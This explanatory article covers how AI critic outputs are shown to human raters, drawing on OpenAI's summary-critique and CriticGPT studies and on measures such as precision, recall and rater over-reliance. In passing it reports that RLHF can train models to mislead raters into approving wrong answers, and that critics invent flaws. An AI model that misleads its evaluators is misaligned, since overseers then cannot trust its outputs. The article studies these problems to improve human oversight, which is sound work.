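# How AI critiques are presented to human raters

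## What raters are shown and how a format is judged

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and scores it, picks the better of two versions, or decides whether a statement is true. Some developers also show raters critiques written by a second AI system, called a critic. Each critique states that the work has a particular flaw. Developers choose how many critiques to show and how to display them. They can mark critiques in the text or list them beside it, and can attach scores, reasons or corrections.

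The judgments matter because developers train on them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training chat assistants. Raters compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters regularly miss some kind of error, training can reward it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge each output from models with and without this training. RLHF made the models more convincing but not more often correct, and the rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task.

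Raters miss many errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), online workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The workers could search the web, and they matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time. Part of the reason is that looking up a fact takes more effort than judging fluency. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) carefully annotated errors themselves and compared the results with crowdworkers' reports. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in text with an assertive tone.

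Even skilled raters with ample time miss errors. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI employed contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors spent around fifty minutes on each review and still caught fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did. The researchers attributed this to short reviews, gaps in the contractors' knowledge (of particular code libraries, for example) and the difficulty of some bugs, in that order. They also re-examined ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic claimed a problem, a person who had read the critique judged that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers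 in which the critic claimed a problem.

Trust in the system adds to the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time, then let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that the problem is likely to be worse with AI-made research, because its errors may not resemble human errors, training selects for work that looks correct to human judges, and reviewers will have a lot of it to check. Wen and colleagues' result points the same way.

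Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that checking a bug somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. A critic can therefore be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided the rater can tell when it is wrong. But McAleese and colleagues worried that contractors would struggle to check critiques that make obscure claims, and a rater who cannot check a critique can only trust it or ignore it.

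### One critique in six forms

Suppose a user asks which capital cities the Danube flows through, and an AI system answers, "The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows through Vienna, Budapest and Prague before it reaches the Black Sea." The Danube does not flow through Prague. A critic that detects this error could present it to the rater in any of the following ways.

| Form | What the rater sees |
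| --- | --- |
| Inline highlight | The answer itself, with a mark on one word: "... through Vienna, Budapest and **Prague** before it reaches the Black Sea." |
| List entry | Beside the answer: "1. Prague is not on the Danube." |
| Bare flag | "This sentence may contain an error." |
| Reasoned critique | "Prague is not on the Danube. It lies on the Vltava, which flows into the Elbe and so towards the North Sea." |
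| Scored critique | "Prague is not on the Danube. Severity: major. Confidence: 92%." |
| Critique with a fix | "Prague is not on the Danube. Replace 'Prague' with 'Belgrade'." |

All six are flags, AI signals that something is wrong at some point in the answer, but they leave the rater with different amounts of work. With the bare flag, the rater has to check the whole sentence. The highlight narrows the search to a span, a marked stretch of text, but gives no grounds. The reason gives the rater something to look up on a map. The fix is a shortcut, but a rater who accepts it will have an answer that still leaves out Bratislava, even though it no longer includes a wrong city.

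Real interfaces combine these forms, and a highlight can open into a reasoned critique when the rater clicks on it. Highlights can't mark an omission, such as the missing Bratislava, because there are no words to highlight. This matters in practice because most of the model-written critiques in Saunders and colleagues' study of summaries pointed out missing content. Some omissions are also hard for critics to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools. The seven errors that none of them caught were all deletions.

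### Precision, recall and reliance

A critic can go wrong about the Danube too. "The river rises in the Alps" would be a false flag, a flag on something that is not a flaw. "Strictly, the Danube begins at Donaueschingen, where two streams meet" would be a nitpick, true but too minor to matter for the judgment. Two ratios summarise how a critic does over many items:

precision = flags that point to real flaws ÷ all flags

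recall = real flaws that are flagged ÷ all real flaws

A critic that flags more problems will usually catch more real flaws but also report more that don't exist, as McAleese and colleagues found with longer critiques. Neither ratio accounts well for nitpicks. They count as real flaws, so a critic can reach high precision while wasting most of the rater's time. For this reason, McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors about nitpicks as well as invented bugs.

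Severity and confidence are easy to confuse. Severity is how much harm a flaw does if it is real, while a confidence score is the AI's stated probability that its flag or verdict is right. A flag on a possibly tenfold overdose in a medical answer might deserve the highest severity but a confidence of 30%, and a single colour scale from yellow to red cannot show both. Neither is simple to obtain. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, discarded malformed outputs, and used the share of remaining runs that gave the most common verdict as the model's confidence. Severity depends on who judges it. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker for mistakes in published AI papers and had people confirm 263 of its flags. The checker rated 76 of these mistakes as potentially substantive and the people rated 86 that way, but only 62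 mistakes received that rating from both.

A format is also judged by how raters use the AI's flags. Raters over-rely on the AI when they follow it where it is wrong or stop checking what it did not flag, and under-rely on it when they disregard it where it is right. An average over all cases can hide both problems. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the DeepMind work, explained that they can be revealed by splitting the results into cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Assisted raters are over-relying if they do worse than unassisted raters on the cases where the AI was wrong, and under-relying if they score below 100% on the cases where it was right.

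### A worked example

In an invented example, 10 of 100 statements are flawed. A rater working alone finds 5 of the flaws and raises no false alarms. A critic then supplies a long list of 20 flags, 8 of them correct (precision 40%, recall 80%). Its developer could shorten the list with a threshold, which hides flags that score below a set level, or with a cap, which limits the number of flags. The short list has 6 flags, 5 of them correct (precision 83%, recall 50%).

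With either list, the rater accepts 90% of the real flags and 20% of the false ones, and doesn't later find a flaw whose flag they rejected. With the long list, the rater finds 7.2 flaws from the flags. If they still read the rest as carefully as before, they also find half of the 2 unflagged flaws, for a total of 8.2. With the short list and the same careful reading, they find 4.5 flaws from the flags and 2.5 of the 5 unflagged ones, for a total of 7.

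| | Flaws found, rater keeps looking | Flaws found, rater stops looking elsewhere | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 5.0 | – | 0 |
| Long list | 8.2 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Short list | 7.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

The rater who treated the short list as complete found 4.5 flaws, fewer than with no help, even though five of the list's six flags were right. Finding one in ten of the unflagged flaws brings the total back to 5. The short list would match the long list only if raters found nine in ten of the flaws that each list leaves out.

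False alarms complicate the ranking. If a false alarm counts as much as a missed flaw, the rater who keeps looking makes 4.2 mistakes with the long list and 3.2 with the short one, so the short list is better for this rater. The rater who stops looking makes 5.2 mistakes with the long list and 5.7 with the short one, but would make only 5 with no list.

The weakest assumption is that raters accept flags at the same rates whichever list they get. A rater who has read a dozen false flags may start to dismiss real ones, and if acceptance of real flags on the long list drops from 90% to 75%, that list loses its lead for the rater who keeps looking. The assumed 20% acceptance rate for false flags may also be too low. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts objected to only 44% of the errors planted in the judge's output, and to 10% of its correct output. They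 caught large errors more often than small ones, and they rarely changed their own rating even after disagreeing with the AI. Judging a lesson is less exact than checking a fact, but if the rater in the example accepted 56% of false flags, the long list would produce 6.7 false alarms.

A less artificial calculation also shows that the benefit of better AI flagging depends on what happens outside the flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error rises from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that meet the error target rises from 17 to 21 if review relies on the AI alone, but only from 25 to 27 if ordinary review continues alongside it.

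### How studies know which flaws are real

The ten flaws are given in the example, but in an experiment somebody has to establish them, and how they do it affects the results.

The most direct way to know what flaws an answer contains is to insert them. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code, describe each bug as if they had caught it in review, and check that a critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Without such a record, researchers cannot distinguish a rater who accepts a valid critique of a bad answer from one who is fooled by a misleading critique of a good answer.

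Inserting flaws makes recall easy to measure, but the flaws may not be the kind that AI systems make. McAleese and colleagues' inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average than bugs from ordinary use, while Litvak's first batch of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. Measuring precision also requires someone to check the comments that don't match an inserted flaw. One model in Litvak's test made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors, but nobody knows how many of its other comments were right, because the papers also had problems that weren't planted.

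Naturally occurring flaws avoid the artificiality of inserted ones, but someone must already have found them. McAleese and colleagues' natural bugs came from answers that a rater had marked down for a clear problem, so they were bugs that people can see. The alternative is to run the critic on real work and check whatever it flags, which measures precision but not recall. Bianchi and colleagues measured the two separately. They checked 316 flags on 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they inserted 90 mistakes into papers of their own, and the checker found 60.0% of them. Multiplying the two percentages could mislead, because they describe different mistakes in different papers.

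Human annotation is not a fixed standard either. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 error marks made by people and judged only 45.3% of them correct, compared with 49.5% of marks made by language models. A critic scored against such human marks loses points whenever it flags a real error that the annotators overlooked.

Sets annotated by experts try to do better, at a price. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, released five of them, each with long solutions to hard questions and expert judgments on what is wrong with the flawed ones. The construction, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, set out in a longer version, mixes the methods above:

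- For 95 mathematics and science questions, a model inserted an error into a correct solution and the researchers reviewed the result.
- For 191 graduate-level science questions, specialists vetted model-drafted wrong solutions and rewrote most of them to make the errors subtler.
- For 648 programming problems, about half the solutions contain a model-inserted bug that failing tests confirm. Programmers also assessed written arguments for and against each solution.
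- For 319 medical questions, the flaws are a model's own, on questions chosen because the model mostly got them wrong. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each.
- For 452 model-written arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, at least two experts judged every sentence.

Even so, the experts often disagreed. In 97 of the medical questions, neither clinician reached the official answer, and the researchers set those aside as unreliable. Of 2,383 sentences on surgery, both reviewers faulted 598 and only one faulted another 479. The researchers labelled those 479 ambiguous and left them out of the scoring. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it makes the test simpler than real use, where a critic will also flag ambiguous sentences and a rater will have to decide about them.

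The sets also separate noticing that a solution is wrong from naming what is wrong with it. A critic could correctly reject the Danube answer but give a false reason, such as "the river rises in the Alps". On the programming arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the best model identified the actual fault 40.1% of the time, and the human experts scored 26.4%. A study that records only whether raters reached the right verdict will miss whether they identified the fault. *FindTheFlaws* tests AI models, so it provides material for experiments on presentation but no results about it.

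### Three kinds of evidence

Most studies compare assisted raters with unassisted ones. Saunders and colleagues, for instance, had some people look for flaws in summaries with the help of model-written critiques and others look without them. If the assisted raters do better, the comparison shows that this critic in this interface is better than no critic. It doesn't isolate whether the wording, the order or the scores caused the improvement, so a plain list might have worked as well.

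A study of formats has to keep the critic and the items fixed and change the display. Jain and colleagues showed ten versions of a fact-checking assistant to separate groups of raters and found that raters over-relied on it when the display included the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence. Such comparisons are rarer, and they need care because changing the format often changes the information too. For example, comparing a highlight with a list entry that has the same wording tests placement, while comparing a highlight with a reasoned critique tests the effects of placement and reasons together.

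Records from deployed systems cover months of real work by people with something at stake. They show which flags users accepted, dismissed or never opened. They seldom record the flaws that nobody flagged, and this omission can reverse the result of a comparison. In the worked example, a log would show an acceptance rate of 48% for the long list and 78% for the short one, so the short list would look clearly better, even for the rater who had stopped reading anything that wasn't flagged.

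## OpenAI's summary study and its ranked list of critiques

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which raters looked for flaws in summaries while seeing a ranked list of AI-written critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the Treasury's responsibilities in an article about the Isle of Man Treasury. The texts were stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. The researchers chose long texts because they expected the critiques to make more difference with them.

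OpenAI trained a large language model to imitate critiques written by its contractors, and the same model wrote the AI summaries. The raters came from the same pool of contractors, so the critiques they read resembled ones their colleagues had written. The researchers acknowledged that a critic trained this way was unlikely to raise a point that no rater would have raised.

### From eight samples to a ranked list

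The list reached the rater in five steps:

1. The critic wrote eight critiques of the summary, each at a different temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. The settings were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest next word, and higher settings produce more varied critiques.
2. The researchers removed duplicates.
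3. They sorted the remaining critiques by a "helpfulness score" that the model itself supplied, presumably with the highest first.
4. The rater saw the list with the score next to each critique.
5. A button beside each critique copied its text into the rater's own form, where the rater could edit it.

The raters were asked to write as many different critiques as they could think of. They gave each one a severity, from minor to critical, and a category such as missing content or inaccuracy. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. They had no time limit and were told to read only as much of the text as they needed.

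### The helpfulness score

To train the model to score critiques, contractors read model-written critiques and marked whether each was valid and helpful. The training set contained about 42,000 of these yes-or-no judgments. To score a new critique, the researchers put the same question to the model and read off the probabilities it gave to the answers "Yes" and "No":

helpfulness score = Pr(Yes) ÷ (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No))

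If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.75. This is close to a confidence score, but it predicts a contractor's opinion of the critique and mixes validity with usefulness. It doesn't measure severity, and Saunders and colleagues suspected that it favoured nitpicks over severe flaws.

The paper's appendix shows ten randomly chosen summaries with the critic's scores and a person's verdict on each critique. People marked as helpful 25 of the 34 critiques that scored above 0.5 and 14 of the 36 that scored lower. The score was therefore informative, but in this small sample a threshold of 0.5 would have hidden more than a third of the helpful critiques.

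The same examples show two problems with sorting by this score. First, a critique of a trivial flaw can score high. All five critiques of one summary concerned the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and the best of them scored 0.73. Second, critiques with the same content tend to get similar scores, so sorting groups them together. For a summary about Noël Oakeshott's family, four separate requests for her children's names remained after duplicates were removed. They scored between 0.939 and 0.948, higher than the other four critiques, and would have filled the top half of the list. But the critic wrote these examples at a single temperature per summary, so the lists in the experiment may have been less repetitive.

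The critic also had to criticise perfect summaries. Its prompt asked whether there were any critiques of the summary and told it to write one if so, but the researchers filled in "Yes" themselves so that a critique always followed. A developer can use the model's own probability of "Yes", which estimates whether the summary has any flaw, to decide whether to request critiques at all, and can then use the helpfulness score to discard weak ones. Saunders and colleagues describe neither filter in the rater experiment. If neither was used, a rater with a flawless summary would still have received a list of critiques, with only their low scores to suggest that nothing was wrong.

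The model's probability that a summary had any flaw was also more accurate than the helpfulness scores. In a separate test on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, it identified the honest one more often, no matter how many critiques the model sampled. The model could apparently tell that some summaries were bad but couldn't explain why, and a list of critiques can't convey those unexplained judgments to a rater.

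### Flaws found with and without the list

The researchers used three kinds of summary: one by the model, one by a person working honestly, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. Raters judged each kind both with and without critiques, giving six conditions. For every question, each condition had a different rater, and none of the six had seen the text before.

Raters with the list reported about 50% more critiques, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary.

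| | Without critiques | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model summaries in which raters reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported critiques judged valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The two figures for hidden flaws each have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. One misleading summary included the false claim that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents crimes by judges. The unassisted rater complained about missing details and overlooked the false claim. The critic flagged it in a critique with a score of 0.57, which the assisted rater copied. The list didn't always help. The hidden flaw in the summary about the Isle of Man Treasury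 was that it left out most of the Treasury's duties. Both raters missed this, and the assisted rater copied a critique with a score of only 0.04 about the customs division.

Assisted raters found more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest gain was in minor ones, and Saunders and colleagues conceded that some of these were nitpicks. Assisted raters also took slightly longer per summary, though the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of critiques the raters wrote. The task left little room for improvement. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the results, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that people can evaluate such a summary in about ten minutes and don't find it difficult.

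### Whether raters checked what they copied

Raters given a list of plausible complaints might report more flaws simply because they copy from it. To test this, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every critique the raters submitted. These writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when raters had the list and 73% when they didn't.

This is good evidence that raters did not copy blindly. If they had copied everything, the valid share should have dropped towards the critic's own success rate, which was probably well below 71%, since people marked only 39 of 70 critiques as helpful in the ten printed examples. Raters were also selective, copying around one critique per summary from a list of up to eight, which is about as many as unassisted raters found by themselves.

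Although the share of invalid critiques stayed constant, their number rose with the total. The figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per misleading summary with the list and 0.23 without it. The validity check covered only the misleading summaries. Nobody established whether a mean rating of 4.9 for the model's summaries was more accurate than 5.6. Raters who see complaints about every summary might become harsher without becoming better judges. It was also unclear whether critiques were easier to judge than summaries, since raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time both when ranking critiques by helpfulness and when comparing summaries.

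The list may also have led raters to search less on their own. If assisted raters copied about as many critiques as unassisted raters found, and reported about 50% more in total, they wrote only about half as many of their own as unassisted raters did. Some of this drop is harmless, since a rater has no reason to type out a flaw that is already on the list. But some raters may have stopped looking once they reached the end of the list, as in the worked example above. The published results don't show how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

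Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied, so most were recorded in the critic's own words. A developer who later tests the critic against these records will partly be comparing it with its own output. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found this effect in a different task. They had 410 crowdworkers label quotations from community discussions by theme, some with suggested labels from a language model. The workers adopted so many of the suggestions that the distribution of labels changed, and language models scored better against the assisted labels.

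### Which part of the screen helped

In the main experiment, assisted raters had critiques, a ranking, scores and a copy button, and the researchers never tested the effects of the ranking, scores or button separately. The button is a particular concern because the main result is a count of reported critiques, and assisted raters could add one with a click while unassisted raters had to type each one. Some of the additional minor flaws may be ones that unassisted raters noticed but didn't think worth typing. This is less of a concern for the hidden flaws, because the writers tried to make those flaws severe, and a rater who noticed one would probably have reported it.

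*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They accepted more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The effort required to report an error therefore influences how many errors people report, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. On OpenAI's screen, raters had to make extra effort to report flaws that the critic had not listed.

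A copy button doesn't necessarily save time overall. Schroeder and colleagues showed suggested labels to some workers as text and to others as selections already highlighted on the form. Workers took 78 seconds per quotation with the text and 66.2 with the highlighted selections, but only 54.3 with no suggestions. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time.

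In an earlier pilot, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques. Raters found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took 6.27, 5.82 and 6.26 minutes respectively, differences small enough to be noise. The second four critiques added almost as much as the first four (0.25 flaws compared with 0.32), so there was no clear sign that longer lists had stopped helping. But the researchers didn't report how many of these flaws were valid, so the longer list may have added mostly nitpicks or errors.

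In another test, the researchers used human severity ratings of critiques to choose the better of two summaries. They chose more accurately when people assessed eight critiques of each summary than when people assessed only the one the critic scored as most helpful. Limiting the list to that one critique would therefore have discarded useful information.

OpenAI also tried linking each critique to its evidence, so that clicking a critique highlighted supporting quotations in the text and buttons scrolled to them. Raters didn't find more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest run of words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time, so most of the saving didn't depend on the model's choice of quotations. OpenAI later attached comments from CriticGPT, its critic for code, to quoted lines.

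There is no similar test of the scores or the order, but the appendix prints ten examples from the rater experiment, chosen at random from those in which every assisted rater copied at least one critique. Of the 38 critiques raters copied in these examples, 20 had scores below 0.5. These raters evidently didn't dismiss a critique because of a low score, but they might have read the high-scoring ones less critically.

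Some researchers now avoid showing ranks and scores because both can encourage people to defer to the leading answer. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, but shuffled them and withheld the model's confidence. The raters still followed the AI's wrong answers. On questions that the model got wrong by itself, the majority answer of three raters was correct 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison is observational. They also had no group that saw a ranked list with scores, so the raters might have done even worse with one. Experiments on fact-checking have since directly tested the effect of displaying confidence.

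### The comparison task the researchers tried first

Saunders and colleagues began with the most direct test of critiques for RLHF, which is whether they help raters choose the best of several answers. Critiques made raters faster at this task, but not when raters were writing critiques themselves. Improvements in accuracy were much harder to establish.

For comparisons, which have no hidden flaw to serve as the correct answer, the researchers used the combined judgment of five unassisted raters as the reference. They then checked whether one assisted rater came closer to it than one unassisted rater. The improvement was statistically significant with critiques written by people, but small and not statistically significant with the model's critiques. This design needed far more labelling to detect an effect, and the researchers abandoned it.

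Part of the difficulty is that a comparison takes several minutes and records only which answer the rater prefers. A good critique affects the data only if it changes that preference, whereas in the main experiment every critique a rater adopted added to the count. The reference is also biased against assistance. If a critique reveals a flaw that all five unassisted raters missed, and the assisted rater changes their preference because of it, the better judgment counts as a mistake.

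Saunders and colleagues chose flaw-finding for the main study partly because they expected it to show a measurable effect most easily. Their clearest results therefore come from a task only indirectly related to the preference judgments used to train a reward model. Human-written critiques did help raters in the comparison task, which suggests that the quality of the model's critiques limited the benefit in 2022 more than the display did, provided that raters saw human and model critiques in the same format.

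## CriticGPT's comments on quoted code and the length of a critique

In June 2024, two years after the summary study, OpenAI published a second critic, CriticGPT, which was based on GPT-4 and reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Each comment now referred to a quoted piece of the code, and raters edited the comments as a draft, instead of picking critiques from a list as earlier raters had. McAleese and colleagues also added a setting that controls how many comments the draft contains, and measured how false flags increase with that number.

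CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings of critiques instead of imitating critiques they had written, as the earlier critic did, so it could raise points that few contractors would have thought of. Contractors compared several critiques of the same code. They had usually just inserted a bug into that code, so they knew what a good critique should mention. OpenAI then trained the critic by RLHF, with a reward model based on these ratings. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made.

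### Comments attached to quoted code

CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then writes a plain-text critique that quotes passages from the answer and comments on each before quoting the next. McAleese and colleagues call the quoted passages highlights, and they print their examples with each comment directly below the code it concerns.

In one example, a user wanted a function that opens a file only if it is in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. It then named a function that does the check properly. The security hole was real, and the quoted line and explanation make it easy to verify.

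The same critique faulted the code for opening files only for reading and for printing error details. The researchers concede that the critic overstated how serious these points were. The published examples have no severity ratings or scores, so a rater has only the wording to indicate severity, and CriticGPT warned of security problems in all three comments.

Another example shows how hard it can be to spot a false criticism. CriticGPT made two specific comments about a short encryption program, one on the choice of library and one on a skipped authentication step. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in the example is made up, but don't say which. A rater who doesn't know the library would have to look up both.

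A comment on quoted code can also point out some omissions. In a third example, the program did not convert a decrypted message back into text, and CriticGPT attached its comment to the line that returned the message. A missing step in a program often has an obvious place where it belongs, unlike the missing Bratislava in the Danube answer.

Comments on quoted code are less suited to flaws that involve many lines, which McAleese and colleagues did not study. McAleese and Trębacz's announcement of the results, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024), lists errors spread across an answer as a problem for future work. The code in the study was also short and included no multi-file projects. OpenAI didn't test another layout, such as the same comments in a separate list or without quotations, so the results don't show how much the quoting helped raters.

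### How the search sets the length

Training made CriticGPT conservative. It raised few false flags but could miss more natural bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did when asked for a critique. To get longer critiques without retraining the critic, the researchers used a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. They start the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, producing four candidates.
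2. The reward model scores the candidates, and the two best go forward.
3. The procedure removes the end-of-text signal from both, along with any final paragraph that has no quotation. It then opens a new quotation, and the critic continues each critique in four different ways.
4. Scoring and continuing repeat until there have been four rounds.
5. From all the critiques produced in all rounds, the procedure selects the one with the highest total:

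total = reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The first round starts with no text and produces 4 candidate critiques. Each of the three later rounds continues 2 critiques in 4 ways, which adds 8 candidates. The total is therefore 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28.

A hypothetical example shows what the length modifier does. Critique A makes two good points, while critique B makes four, some of them weaker, and has a lower reward score.

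| | Reward score | Highlights | Total at modifier 0.1 | Total at modifier 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critique A | 2.0 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Critique B | 1.5 | 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The modifier is the drop in reward score that the developer will accept for one more highlight. B scores 0.5 less than A and has two more highlights, so the two critiques tie at a modifier of 0.25. The rater would see A at a modifier of 0.1 and B at 0.4.

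McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. They used the setting that averaged about four as the default. Unlike a cap, the modifier lets the number of highlights vary from answer to answer.

The search selects whole critiques, so a weak comment can reach the rater because the others in the same critique are strong, whereas in the summary study each critique had its own score. During the search, the critic can see its earlier comments when it writes a new one, which should reduce the repetition seen in the summary lists. But every candidate begins with a forced quotation, so the search cannot return an empty critique, and raters would get at least one comment even on flawless code.

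Raters also have a lot to read. In the training data, answers with inserted bugs averaged 396 tokens (words or parts of words). Model-written critiques of them averaged 310 tokens, and human-written critiques averaged 126.

### Longer critiques and false flags

To measure the effect of length, contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated on seven-point scales whether each critique missed a clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a "fake problem".

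As the modifier rises, the critiques become more comprehensive but contain more nitpicks and made-up bugs. The search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's most precise ones.

The curve doesn't show that the additional comments were worse than the first ones. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two comments then has a 36% chance of containing at least one false comment, and a critique with four has a 59% chance, although precision is 80% in both cases. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that the CriticGPT results are preferences or comparisons of whole critiques. A developer deciding whether to show a fifth comment needs to know how often the fifth comment is right.

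All the code used for the curve contained a bug that a rater had already found. In ordinary work, raters also see plenty of correct code, and false flags on it could follow a different pattern. The ratings were somewhat unreliable too. The curve depends on whether a critique was comprehensive and whether it contained nitpicks, and contractors agreed with each other less on those questions than on whether it mentioned a known bug.

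McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which point on the curve is best for raters. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings separately at each setting and train a model on each set of ratings, which was too expensive.

More recent models show a similar tradeoff. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of AI comments on proposed code changes, the Haiku and DeepSeek models found more of the known issues than Sonnet and GPT-4o but also made up more issues. The rate of made-up issues ranged from 0.193 for GPT-4o to 0.417 for a Llama model. False flags also remain common in review tools. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), people checked 150 comments from eleven review tools and judged that 91 identified real issues.

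OpenAI's assessment of CriticGPT changed too. In 2024 the company announced that it was starting to integrate similar models into its raters' work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They control the newer code reviewer with written instructions, which range from reporting only critical, certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. For developers they chose fewer comments and higher precision. For automatic checks during training they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes. Neither choice settles the best critique length for raters who produce training data. Their situation resembles both, since a missed error can end up in the training data, but a person has to spend time on every false flag.

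### Pre-filled critiques

For some reviews, McAleese and colleagues filled in the contractor's form with CriticGPT's critique in advance. The contractor could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Each comment counted unless the contractor removed it, whereas in the summary study a critique counted only if the rater copied it. A careless rater who changes nothing therefore submits every false flag in CriticGPT's critique, but would submit no critiques in the summary study.

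The contractors often kept the draft's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. Their finished reviews were more comprehensive than those of unassisted contractors and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer nitpicks and made-up bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than unassisted reviews. Models alone did not produce critiques this comprehensive with so few nitpicks and made-up bugs at any length setting.

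Since contractors added little, most of the improvement probably came from deleting false or trivial comments. The critiques didn't become less comprehensive, so contractors can't have deleted many important true comments, unless their few additions made up for the loss. But the editing didn't clearly produce better critiques overall. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

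Deleting the right comments takes skill. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the later article, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they were not responsible for. She had rejected comments on her own code and discovered only after an hour's work that they were right. OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that raters sometimes mislabel answers after reading made-up flaws.

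OpenAI did not compare pre-filled comments with the same comments in a separate list, but an outside experiment shows how a pre-filled review affects the search for other flaws. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) had 29 developers, with an average of eleven years' programming experience, review small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs. Developers started a third of the 72 reviews with no comments, a third with a GPT-4 review already attached to the code, and a third with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last kind themselves and presented it as AI output.

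| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean problems in the pre-filled review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Mean number of these that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Mean problems in the submitted review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
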